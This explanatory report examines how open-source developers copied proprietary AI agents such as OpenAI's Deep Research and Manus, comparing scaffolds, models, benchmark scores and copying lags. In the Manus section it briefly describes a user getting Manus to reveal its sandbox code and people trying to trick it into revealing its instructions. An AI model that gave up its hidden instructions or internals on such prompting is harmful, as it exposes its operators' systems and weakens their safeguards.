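# Open-source copies of proprietary AI agents and what they mean for holding back

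## What gets copied when an agent product is copied?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over a series of steps, with little or no human input between them. Some agents search the web and write up what they find. Others operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, which the industry calls computer use. Companies sell agents as finished products, and outside developers often publish free imitations soon after launch. OpenAI released Deep Research, a web research agent, at the start of February 2025. About a day later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for download, published *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), with code for a similar agent that anyone could run and change. Developers have since imitated Manus, a general-purpose agent, and several computer-use agents.

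What gets copied matters to any company that has built an autonomous feature and is unsure whether to release it. Withholding the feature may achieve little if others can rebuild it within days. But "rebuild" can mean several things, because some parts of an agent product are much harder to copy than others.

### Four layers

The model is a large neural network that takes in text, and usually images, and generates text. On its own, it can propose a web search but cannot run one.

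To work as an agent, a model needs a scaffold (also called a harness or agent framework), the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps. The scaffold sends the model the goal and the record so far, carries out the action in the model's reply, adds the result to the record and repeats. Scaffolds can be quite simple. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a general-purpose one for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large comparison of agents. It runs a planning step every four steps and stops after 200.

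The next layer is the tools and environment that the agent's actions operate on. Kapoor and colleagues gave their agent a search engine, a web browser, a Python interpreter, a command line, a file editor and a second model to process images. A computer-use agent needs a whole computer, often a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that its operators can seal off and reset.

The last layer is the service, which is everything a company adds to offer the agent to the public: accounts, payment, servers, usage limits and monitoring for abuse. Many safeguards are in this layer, but others are elsewhere. A refusal can come from the model's training, a request for confirmation before a purchase can come from the scaffold, and the isolation of a virtual machine is part of the environment. Anyone who replaces a layer loses its safeguards unless they rebuild them.

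Researchers often count only two of these parts, the model and the scaffold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) treats an agent this way, and Hugging Face described Deep Research in the same terms. That division is good enough for testing, but it leaves out much of what a customer pays for.

### One question, step by step

One task from the GAIA benchmark shows what each layer does. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious to answer, each with one short answer that a program can check. People answered 92% of them correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%.

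The question, which Hugging Face quotes as a hard example, is which fruits in the 2008 painting "Embroidery from Uzbekistan" were also on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. The only clue to the liner is that it was later used as a floating prop for the film "The Last Voyage". The answer must list the fruits in plural form, separated by commas, clockwise from the top of the painting.

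In a finished product, the user types this into a web page. The service checks the account, assigns a server and opens a session. The scaffold adds instructions and a description of the available tools to the question, then sends it all to the model. The model might reply with a plan (find the painting, identify the ship, find the menu, compare) and a first action, such as searching for the painting's title. The search happens only when the scaffold extracts that action from the reply and runs it through the search tool. The scaffold then puts the results into the next message to the model.

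When the painting turns up, either the model identifies the fruits and their positions itself or, if it can't read images, the scaffold passes the picture to another model that can. The scaffold must also keep the result, because the clockwise order isn't needed until the end, perhaps dozens of steps later. To search for the menu, the model needs the ship's name, which it gets from a page about the film. The menu may survive only as a scan in an archive, which a browser that returns plain text will miss. The model then has to come up with another way to find it, and the scaffold has to allow enough steps to try. Once the model has both lists, it compares them, sorts the fruits and writes the answer in the required form. The scaffold detects the final answer and ends the loop, and the service displays the answer.

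A weakness in any layer can spoil the result. People who tried Hugging Face's public demo complained of queues of more than 100 users and waits of about an hour, which were a fault of the service, followed by an error message from OpenAI. In one case the agent had accumulated 419,624 tokens (fragments of words) for a model that accepted 128,000, because the scaffold had failed to trim its record.

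Kapoor and colleagues measured how much the layers depend on one another. They ran Hugging Face's scaffold on GAIA with a range of models, and scores ranged from 19.4% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5. Switching from Hugging Face's scaffold to the general-purpose one raised some scores and lowered others. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set to reason at length, rose from 35.8% to 64.2%, while Claude Opus 4 fell from 57.6% to 30.3%. The performance of a copied scaffold therefore depends on which model it runs and how well the two fit.

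### Open source, open weights and API access

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. When agents are copied, the term properly applies to scaffolds and tools. A model also has code, but its abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A model has open weights if anyone can download those numbers and run them. People can also modify such a model, but the standard definition of open source requires the data recipe as well, and without it they cannot retrace how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that included this recipe.

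A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders reach it through the developer's own products or through an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests and receive replies. An open-source scaffold can use a closed model through an API, so a copy can be open in one layer and closed in another. According to LatestLY's *Hugging Face Releases 'Open Deep Research' Agent As Open-Source* (2025), Hugging Face's free copy of OpenAI's agent ran on o1, a closed OpenAI model. The original used a better model, which OpenAI described, in a quotation in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica*, as a version of o3, then unreleased, optimised for web browsing and data analysis.

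| Layer | OpenAI's Deep Research at launch | Hugging Face's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A version of o3 optimised for browsing; closed | OpenAI's o1, through the API; closed |
| Scaffold | Largely undisclosed | Hugging Face's own code; open source |
| Tools and environment | Probably the browser from Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, by Hugging Face's guess | A text-only browser and a file reader from Microsoft's Magentic-One agent; open source |
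| Service | OpenAI's accounts and servers | A public demo, or the user's own machine |

Anyone who builds on an API depends on the company that provides it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name, and that one update to OpenAI's API broke several scaffolds at once. A company can also withdraw a model. Kwa and colleagues could not test the original GPT-3 because OpenAI no longer offered it. A developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. For a developer or government trying to stop a dangerous use, this is the most important difference between copies that call an API and copies that run on downloaded weights.

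### Three copying lags

A copying lag is the time between a product's launch and a copy that matches it on a stated measure. Reports of copies "in 24 hours" seldom state the measure, and at least three are in use:

1. Time to a working imitation. The clock stops when outsiders can run software that attempts the same kind of task, however badly.
2. Time to a similar score with any model. The copy has to come close to the original on a benchmark, but it may use a closed model through an API.
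3. Time to a similar score with open weights only. The copy has to do as well with a model that anyone can download.

Building a working imitation takes mostly programming, and much of the code may already exist, as with the tools Hugging Face borrowed. A copy with a similar score usually has to wait until someone sells access to a good enough model. For an open-weights version, someone has to train such a model and release it for free, as the Chinese company Alibaba did with Tongyi DeepResearch, a research agent that McConnon, in *Deep research on a dime*, describes as open source and cheap to run. The lag for an open-weights copy can never be shorter than the lag for a copy using any model, because the first kind of copy also counts as the second.

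Press coverage tends to confuse building a working imitation with matching the original's performance. Hugging Face built a working imitation in a day, but by its own figures the copy scored twelve points below the original on GAIA. Tom's Guide nonetheless wrote that the copy had already matched the original's benchmark performance. The comparison also depends on which version counts as the original, because companies keep improving their products. A copy that reaches the launch-day score may still be well behind the version on sale by then.

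### What the benchmarks measure

GAIA suits research agents, but it mostly tests finding and combining information. Mialon and colleagues deliberately left out tasks such as posting a comment or booking a meeting, so two agents with equal scores may differ widely in their ability to take actions like these.

The usual test for computer use is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which gives agents 369 tasks to carry out with mouse and keyboard on a real operating system. A script then inspects the machine to check, for example, whether the agent deleted the cookies it was told to delete. Scores should be reported with the version of the test, because XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, later addressed more than 300 issues and renamed the result OSWorld-Verified. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a separate and much harder test, with an average of over 250 agent steps per task against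 fewer than 30 in the original. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the newer test has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours each.

The third measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results:

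p = σ(β(log h − log t))

p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the common misreading that the horizon is how long an agent can work unattended. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

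Equal ratios in time horizon are not equally hard to cover, which also matters when converting a gap in time horizon into a copying lag. Nguyen and Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much current work is at the far end of that scale. Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), citing The Information, puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week.

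All three benchmarks favour work that a program can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR added more open-ended tasks in November 2026, its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A copy could match the original on every checkable score and still be worse at open-ended work.

### Ways of holding back

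Suppose a company has built an agent that can shop online and pay. The company might keep the agent internal, where staff may still use it. It might launch the agent to a small group, such as selected testers or vetted customers. Or it might launch the agent to everyone with limits, such as having it fill the basket but stop at the payment page until the user confirms, or having it refuse certain sites.

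Imitators get the most from a public launch that limits what the product can do. They can try the product, and they often have a published score to aim for, as Hugging Face did with Deep Research even though OpenAI had disclosed little about the scaffold. An imitator who writes a new scaffold can also leave out limits such as stopping at the payment page. A launch to a few people gives outsiders less to study, but hearing that the feature exists and works may be enough to prompt them to build it. If the company never mentions the feature, outsiders have nothing to copy. They may still come up with the same idea independently, but there would be no launch date from which to measure a copying lag.

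Companies can also hold back a single layer. OpenAI sold Deep Research while the o3 model inside it was not available separately, so Hugging Face had to use o1 instead. Withholding the agent while selling its model through an API is a much weaker measure, because customers can write the missing scaffold themselves. Unilateral restraint means that one developer delays, limits or withholds a feature without any promise that others will do the same. How long this delays copies depends first on the layer. The delay may be only days for a scaffold, while for a model it lasts until a competitor offers one as good.

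## How was OpenAI's Deep Research copied in a day?

OpenAI launched Deep Research on Sunday, 2 February 2025. Its launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), described an agent that would spend 5 to 30 minutes on the web and return a cited report. At first only Pro subscribers could use it, and they were limited to 100 queries a month. SiliconANGLE had published *OpenAI’s ChatGPT can now perform comprehensive research for its users* (2025) by 22:47 Eastern time that evening.

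About 22 hours after that, the developer David Zhang opened a public code repository for an imitation. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, gives the time as 01:27 UTC on 4 February, still the evening of 3 February in America. Hugging Face published its copy on Tuesday, 4 February. The famous 24 hours were the planned length of the Hugging Face team's sprint, and the copy came out between one and two days after OpenAI's launch.

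The idea was older than any of these. In December 2024, Google had released a product also called Deep Research. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a standard language model without the extra training in step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's had. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* compared the two products on the same query and found Google's report, at about 2,000 words, shallower throughout. An open-source project, GPT Researcher, dated from 2023. Its developers added a mode for longer investigations on 26 February 2025 and announced it in GPT Researcher's *Introducing Deep Research* (2025).

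So outsiders already knew how to build software that searched the web and wrote up the results. OpenAI's version was better, but by less than you would expect from the excitement about it. On GAIA, the benchmark of tedious questions with short answers, OpenAI reported a score of 67.36% with a single attempt at each question, compared with 63.64% for the best earlier system.

### Assembling the copy

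Hugging Face started from smolagents, its own small library for building agents, which supplies the usual agent loop. The team's main design choice was the form in which the model writes its actions.

Many scaffolds ask for JSON, a text format for structured data. The model writes the name of a tool and the inputs for it, the scaffold makes that one call, and the model then writes the next. A code agent writes a short program instead. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* shows the difference with an agent that compares the price of a smartphone across countries. In simplified form, the model might write:

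```python
for country in ["Germany", "Japan", "Brazil"]:
    price = find_price("phone", country)
    rate = exchange_rate(country, "USD")
    tax = sales_tax(country)
    print(country, price * rate * (1 + tax))
```

With one JSON call per step, the same work takes nine steps for the lookups, plus the arithmetic, while the program does it all in one step. Hugging Face cited a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues in which code actions needed about 30% fewer steps on average. Each step is another paid request to the model, so the agent also becomes about 30% cheaper to run. In long tasks, code also lets the agent store an image or a table in a variable and reuse it several steps later. Models are trained on a great deal of code, so they write it well.

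The Hugging Face team took a text-only browser and a file reader from Microsoft's Magentic-One and made few changes to them. The team wrote that full performance would need a browser that lets the agent see pages and click on them, like the one in OpenAI's Operator.

Little of this was new code. The loop, the tools and the benchmark all existed before OpenAI's launch, and the team could rent a model. The team spent most of the sprint fitting the parts together and testing them.

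### How much of the score came from the scaffold?

Hugging Face reported all its results on GAIA's validation set, the part of the benchmark with public answers:

| System | Score on GAIA's validation set |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 67.36% |
| Hugging Face's copy, actions in code | 55.15% |
| Magentic-One | about 46% |
| Hugging Face's copy, actions in JSON | 33% |

A scaffold can make a large difference to an agent's score. Hugging Face tested two versions of its copy that differed only in the action format, and their scores were 22 points apart, nearly twice the gap that remained between the better version and OpenAI's product.

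It is harder to work out how much of the remaining 12 points OpenAI owed to its scaffold and how much to its model. Write S(m, s) for the score of model m in scaffold s, and call OpenAI's browsing version of o3 "o3-b". The published scores are S(o3-b, OpenAI) = 67.36 and S(o1, HF) = 55.15. One way to divide the gap is:

gap = [S(o3-b, OpenAI) − S(o3-b, HF)] + [S(o3-b, HF) − S(o1, HF)]

The first bracket is the scaffold's share and the second is the model's. Both contain S(o3-b, HF), the score OpenAI's model would have had in Hugging Face's scaffold, which nobody outside OpenAI could measure. The calculation could instead use the score o1 would have had in OpenAI's scaffold, but nobody outside could measure that either. The two methods agree only if a better scaffold adds the same number of points to every model, and in tests by Kapoor and colleagues, the same change of scaffold helped some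 models and hurt others.

OpenAI trained its model on tasks that required a browser and a Python tool, so the model had learned to work with those kinds of tools and might have done worse with unfamiliar ones.

Researchers can now run the missing kind of test on models they have access to. *CORE* (2026) compares scaffolds for research agents with GPT-5.4 and two open-weights models. For each model, it changes the scaffold but keeps the weights, settings and context budget (how much text the agent may hold at once) the same. This measures the scaffold's effect for each model separately, which is probably the best one can do.

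The 12-point gap is a rough figure. It amounts to about 20 of the validation set's 165 questions. OpenAI found that the answers had leaked widely online and blocked several websites during its test. Hugging Face doesn't mention blocking any in its post. If its agent could open those pages, its score may be too high.

### The copy ran on OpenAI's own model

Hugging Face's agent ran on OpenAI's o1, although The Decoder wrongly reported that the team relied on open-source language models. Aymeric Roucher, who led the project, explained the choice to Ars Technica by saying that the agent "worked well" with o1, according to Futurism. Users could switch to another model, and Ars Technica noted that it could be one with open weights, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Hugging Face Clones OpenAI's Deep Research In 24 Hours*. But the agent's 55.15% score came from running it with o1, and Hugging Face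 listed tests with open models such as DeepSeek's R1 among its next steps.

This matters because, according to OpenAI's launch post, the company had trained the model behind Deep Research with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks were hard browsing and reasoning problems, from which the model learned to plan a search, give up on dead ends and change course when it found something unexpected. Hugging Face instead described Deep Research as an internal framework plus a language model that one could choose from OpenAI's current list. On that description, someone who writes a good framework and rents a good model has everything needed to copy it.

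Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, two leaders of the product, focused on this training in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. They contrasted it with agents whose developers set the sequence of steps in advance. OpenAI had used similar methods to train o1 to reason, but the practice at browsing was specific to Deep Research. A scaffold could not supply that practice, and in February 2025 customers could not pay to use the trained model in their own software.

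The first copy therefore reproduced the layer that OpenAI had kept secret, or at least provided a workable substitute for it, without changing the model.

### A research agent in under 500 lines

Zhang's program shows how small a scaffold can be. The project's description, which survives in *Open Deep Research*, a copy kept by marietss, sets a limit of 500 lines of code. In Hugging Face's agent the model decides what to do at every step. Zhang instead fixed the order of operations in the program and used a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to fill in each one:

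1. The user enters a question and chooses a breadth (4 by default) and a depth (2 by default).
2. The model asks follow-up questions to narrow the request.
3. The model writes a batch of search queries, with breadth setting how many. Firecrawl, a commercial search and page-reading service, runs them and returns the text.
4. The model reduces the results to a few short findings and suggests new directions to explore.
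5. If any depth remains, the program returns to step 3 with the new directions and the findings so far.
6. When the depth runs out, the model writes a report from all the findings.

This design is recursive, meaning that the search procedure starts copies of itself. Breadth sets how many lines of inquiry the agent opens at once, and depth sets how far it follows each. Because every search can lead to several more, the cost rises steeply with depth.

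From the outside, the program looks much like OpenAI's product, which also asks clarifying questions before it starts (*Agents Go Deep*). Zhang advertised "the same capability without paying $200", the monthly price of the Pro plan. In *The Agent Deep Dive*, Jannik (2025) tested that claim on one question, about why ChatGPT's speech recognition seemed better than its rivals' when OpenAI's Whisper model was free. Zhang's agent wrote about 12,000 characters in 3 minutes 34 seconds and cost about 71 cents to run. OpenAI's drew on 27 sources and wrote about 87,000 characters in about six minutes.

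A longer report isn't necessarily a better one, and a single question proves little. Still, Jannik judged OpenAI's reasoning to be significantly stronger and attributed this to o3 and its training for the task. Zhang's copy had no GAIA score to compare with the original's. It is a fair example of a working imitation because it did the same kind of job within a day of the launch and for less money, though not as well.

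### Training the model as well

To go further, someone had to train a model for research and release its weights. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab did this with Tongyi DeepResearch and explained the method in its *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The model has 30.5 billion parameters (weights) but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token, which keeps it cheap to run.

Alibaba started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, one of its own open models, which had been trained to predict text but had little training as an agent. In the first stage, Alibaba continued the text-prediction training on large numbers of machine-made records of agents planning, searching and making decisions. In the second stage, it trained the model to imitate successful research sessions by other models, which is a form of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Alibaba says those other models were open-source,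 so this stage did not depend on access to OpenAI's product.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, as at OpenAI. The model makes several attempts at a question with real tools, and each attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Training then compares each attempt with the average for that question:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. Alibaba therefore kept replacing questions that had become too easy with harder ones.

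Alibaba generated its research questions automatically, avoiding what might have been the expensive part, since people take a long time to write good ones. It linked facts from the web into a network, selected part of it, and made the details vaguer until the answer was hard to find. It also ran many of its early experiments on an offline copy of Wikipedia, because live searches cost money and fail unpredictably. Its researchers concluded that good data and a stable practice environment mattered more than the choice of training algorithm.

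The scaffold, by contrast, was about as simple as possible. The model reasoned, called a tool and read the result in a loop, with five tools available and at most 128 tool calls per question. Alibaba kept it simple because it expected elaborate scaffolds to become obsolete as models improve.

On 16 September 2025 Alibaba measured these scores, averaged over three runs, and set them beside OpenAI's:

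| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenAI's Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 32.9 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are very hard to find online) | 43.4 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (a Chinese counterpart) | 46.7 | 42.9 |

The lead on GAIA is uncertain because the two scores may come from different sets of questions. OpenAI's score covers questions with images as well as text. Alibaba's agent reads only text, and developers of such agents often use just the text questions, as *Glasseek* (2026) does with a version it labels GAIA-Text. BrowseComp is the better test of persistent searching, and the open model was eight points behind on it. It passed OpenAI's score only in a "heavy mode", where several copies of the agent research the question separately and a model combines their reports. That raised the score to 58.3 but took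 several times as much computation.

Alibaba's table also helps with the comparison missing in February. It lists o3, which OpenAI had put on general sale by the time the table was published, at 49.7 on BrowseComp, within two points of Deep Research. Other models that Alibaba classed as simple-loop agents scored far lower, with DeepSeek-V3.1 at 30.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.2. Much of Deep Research's ability on this test therefore seems to have come from o3 itself, although o3 may have been using OpenAI's own browsing tools.

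### Open research agents in 2026

The next open system to pass Deep Research on BrowseComp was Kimi K2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a score of 60.2% without a heavy mode. Since then, the strongest open research agents have mostly been general models that developers also train to search, write code and use other tools.

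Small specialised agents have also improved. The larger of two agents in *Glasseek*, with 9 billion parameters, scored 61.6 on BrowseComp in October 2026, ten points above OpenAI's original product and slightly above Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro, at 59.2. A model of this size can run on a good desktop graphics card. The agent reached 55.5 after the first phase of training, in which it imitated example sessions. Reinforcement learning and a method for condensing its growing record added the rest.

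Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 5 November. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, lists a BrowseComp score of 92.1 for K3.1 Pro, against 91.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 90.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

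An open model thus leads two of the best closed ones on the test where Tongyi DeepResearch had trailed, but the lead is too small to mean much. Developers run BrowseComp with their own scaffolds, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* takes competitors' scores from their own announcements. It reports that K3 scored 91.2 when the scaffold condensed the record at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it did not. Changing that one setting made a difference of 0.8 points, which is more than K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra. These models all score above 90, so the benchmark has little room left to separate good systems. Researchers have begun to publish harder benchmarks, such as *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), which adds more languages and material other than text.

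The open model, K3.1 Pro, does less well in broader comparisons. Agent Arena, which rates models from real users' sessions, ranked it first among open-weights models and 13th overall. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a general index of ability.

K3.1 Pro is also very large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, as 问舟 points out. For K3, which is the same size, Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 AI chips. Anyone may download such a model, but most people who want to use it will have to rent it from a company that can run it.

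### Copying lags for Deep Research

These dates let us estimate each copying lag, counted from 2 February 2025. Here, a copy matches Deep Research when it reaches the score OpenAI reported, 67.36% on GAIA or 51.5% on BrowseComp.

| What the copy had to do | First system here to do it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the same kind of task | Zhang's and Hugging Face's agents | 1 to 2 days |
| Match on GAIA with any model | Claude Sonnet 4 in a simple loop (68.3%) | 3.5 to 7.5 months |
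| Match on GAIA with open weights | Tongyi DeepResearch (70.9%) | 7.5 months |
| Match on BrowseComp with open weights | Kimi K2 Thinking (60.2%) | 9 months |

The second row gives a range because the Claude result has two possible dates. Alibaba reported it in September 2025, but Anthropic had sold the model since May, and anyone with a comparable scaffold could have got a similar score from then on. For BrowseComp, the lag with any model was at most the same nine months, since Kimi K2 Thinking also counts towards that measure.

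Both GAIA lags may be underestimates, since they depend on Alibaba's tests and it is unclear which questions Alibaba used. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, Hugging Face's scaffold reached only 62.8% even with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. So the most famous copy of Deep Research still had not matched the original's launch score six months later.

OpenAI had also improved Deep Research by then. In July 2025 it added a visual browser as part of ChatGPT agent. Hugging Face had said its copy lacked such a browser. All of these lags measure the time taken to match the version released on 2 February, but by September customers were already using a better one.

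## Why could the software around Manus be rebuilt in three hours?

A month after OpenAI launched Deep Research, a small Chinese company released Manus, an agent for a much wider range of tasks. It could screen CVs, plan trips, analyse shares and build websites. *Manus AI launched in China, challenging GPT and DeepSeek* (Cheng, 2025) dated the launch to 6 March 2025 and reported the company's claim that Manus had beaten OpenAI's models at all three difficulty levels of the GAIA benchmark.

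Few people could examine Manus, because it was an invitation-only preview and, as Fortune (2025) noted, the company had released no code, weights or detailed paper. Some people with invitations complained that it was slow, crashed before finishing or got facts wrong, and Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product". Others praised its results, including the cancer researcher Derya Unutmaz, though it took longer than Deep Research. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), Zhang Tao, a product partner at Manus, admitted that the company had built its infrastructure only for demonstrations.

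Manus had a lot of publicity but very little capacity to serve users, which gave outside developers a good reason to build their own version. The best-known copy, OpenManus, advertised that it worked "without an Invite Code".

### What Manus itself ran on

Manus's launch video mentioned "several distinct models" without naming them. Within days, an X user called Jian asked Manus for the code that ran inside its sandbox (the sealed virtual machine where it works), and Manus provided it. Jian concluded that the agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser.

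Yichao Ji, Manus's co-founder and chief scientist, confirmed the basic design on 10 March. Manus ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that the company had trained further, and the team was testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ji added that Manus would not exist without open source. Claude, its main model, was closed, but any paying Anthropic customer could use it, and the browser tool was free to everyone. The company's own work was the scaffold, the extra training of the Qwen models and the service.

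Ji also outlined the scaffold. Users communicate only with an executor agent, while a planner agent and a knowledge agent work in the background. The executor has no access to the other agents' information, which keeps its context short. Ji said this was also why people who tried to trick Manus into revealing its instructions usually got made-up ones.

*Manus Autonomous AI Agent* gives a fuller description. OpenAI's Deep Research wrote it for renschni as a plan for rebuilding Manus from open-source parts. It says that Manus takes one action at a time and waits for the result before choosing the next. Manus also keeps a checklist in a file and ticks off each step, so its plan survives even when the record of its work grows too long for the model to hold. These details are plausible, but the source is weak. An AI system wrote it largely from leaked prompts, and it describes Manus's actions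 as Python programs in one place and as structured tool calls in another.

### Three hours of work, and what went into it

Liang, Xiang and colleagues wrote in *OpenManus* that they launched their prototype "within 3 hours". They did not say when the three hours began, so the figure could mean the time since they heard of Manus or the time they spent programming. Either way, OpenManus appeared on the day Manus launched. Thompson, in *OpenManus Achieves 33,000 GitHub Stars in Under 10 Days*, dates the release to 6 March and reports that the project received more than 16,000 stars in its first two days. Users of the code-hosting site GitHub give stars to projects to bookmark them.

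Other people had the same idea. Ecosyste.ms lists a separate project, also called OpenManus, that a developer known as henryalps created at 10:42 UTC on 6 March. CAMEL-AI, a community of agent researchers, published its own alternative, OWL, that week.

None of the developers who copied Manus could have worked from its code, since Jian's discovery came later, but they didn't need it. The five people behind OpenManus came from MetaGPT, an established open-source project for building agents, and already knew how to write an agent loop. They credited Browser Use and Anthropic's computer-use code with "basic support", so the copy relied on the same browser software as the original.

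The user types a request into a command-line window, and the model then runs the usual agent loop of planning, calling a tool and reading the result until it judges the task complete. The browser steps run through Playwright, a free browser-control library, according to SourcePulse's *OpenManus by FoundationAgents*. In another mode, several agents share a task, as Manus's planner and executor do, but Liang and colleagues labelled this mode unstable.

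OpenManus has no model of its own. Before the first run, the user fills in a short settings file with the name of a model, the web address of the company that serves it and an API key (a secret code that identifies a paying customer). The example file uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The team could work so fast because it was mostly connecting existing parts, as Hugging Face's team had done a month earlier. Manus's launch mainly gave the team a description of a product that people wanted.

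### What the copy lacked

Liang and colleagues called OpenManus "a simple implementation" and asked for suggestions. They gave no benchmark scores. They also offered no hosted service, so users had to install Python and a set of libraries, pay for a model and run the agent on their own machines. Manus ran in the cloud, where anyone with an invitation could use it from a web page, and it could keep working after they switched off their computer.

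No published test from those weeks seems to have compared Manus and OpenManus on the same tasks. Manus's GAIA results came from its own company, and OpenManus had none. The gap in performance can't be worked out from the parts the two agents share, because a scaffold's effect on the score depends so much on the model it runs. A working imitation appeared less than a day after Manus, but how long a copy that performs as well would take is unknown, with either a closed model or open weights.

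Manus was unreliable too, which makes its lead over the copies harder to judge. But the company could see where thousands of users' tasks failed and improve the agent accordingly. Developers of software that runs on users' own machines learn only about the failures that users report.

To go beyond the scaffold, the OpenManus team and researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced OpenManus-RL, a project to train models for agent work by reinforcement learning. This kind of training set OpenAI's Deep Research apart from its first copies, and it takes far longer than the three hours spent on the scaffold.

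### Renting a model from a competitor

Manus and OpenManus shared a weakness, because both rented their main model. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, writes that additional Manus users mainly generate API calls to other companies' models, and counts this as a strength because Manus needs little extra hardware. But each call costs money, and the companies that set the price also sell agents, so a scaffold company can end up competing with its own supplier. Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year* describes how OpenAI combined its computer-use and research agents in ChatGPT agent, while Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, web search and sub-agents.

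A supplier can also refuse to sell. Sacra reports that Anthropic restricted access to its models for companies with headquarters in China. Manus closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan, laid off staff there, moved its founders and headquarters to Singapore and set up an American company. Sacra gives both Anthropic's restriction and tighter US regulation as background to these changes, so they can't be credited to the restriction alone. But the restriction applied to companies based in China regardless of what their scaffolds did, so a company in Manus's position had to move, change models or lose access.

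Cutting off access to the model would work much less well against OpenManus than against Manus, which is one customer with one contract. OpenManus is a set of files on thousands of computers, and each user has a separate API key. To block it, the model's seller would have to recognise the program from the pattern of its requests, or forbid such use in its terms and then find the people who ignore them. Users who lost access could still run the agent by putting another company's model and address in the settings file, though it might perform better or worse.

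A seller's refusal therefore delays a copy only until someone else offers a good enough model. If only one company's model has the ability a feature needs, that company can withhold the feature from scaffold builders by refusing to serve them. If three companies have such models, all three must refuse. Once someone releases a good enough model with open weights, refusing to serve builders no longer prevents a copy.

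### Coding agents take on larger targets

OpenManus was a small program written by people who had built similar ones. Since then, coding agents, which write, run and correct software, have made it feasible for very few people to copy much larger products.

In early October 2026 Brandon Thomas, a software engineer with 15 years' experience, released ArtCraft, a set of free imitations of seven Adobe programs for photo editing, illustration, video, effects, page layout and PDF files. Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, reports that Thomas used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the programming language Rust, and that the programs ran on Windows, macOS and Linux, including Linux, which Adobe has never officially supported. According to the headline of PHLEARN's *ArtCraft* (2026), cloning Photoshop took two weeks. Press reports called Thomas a lone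 developer, but Rao (2026), in *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation*, quotes a co-founder, Michael Caffrey, who said they "were shocked by how well they actually worked".

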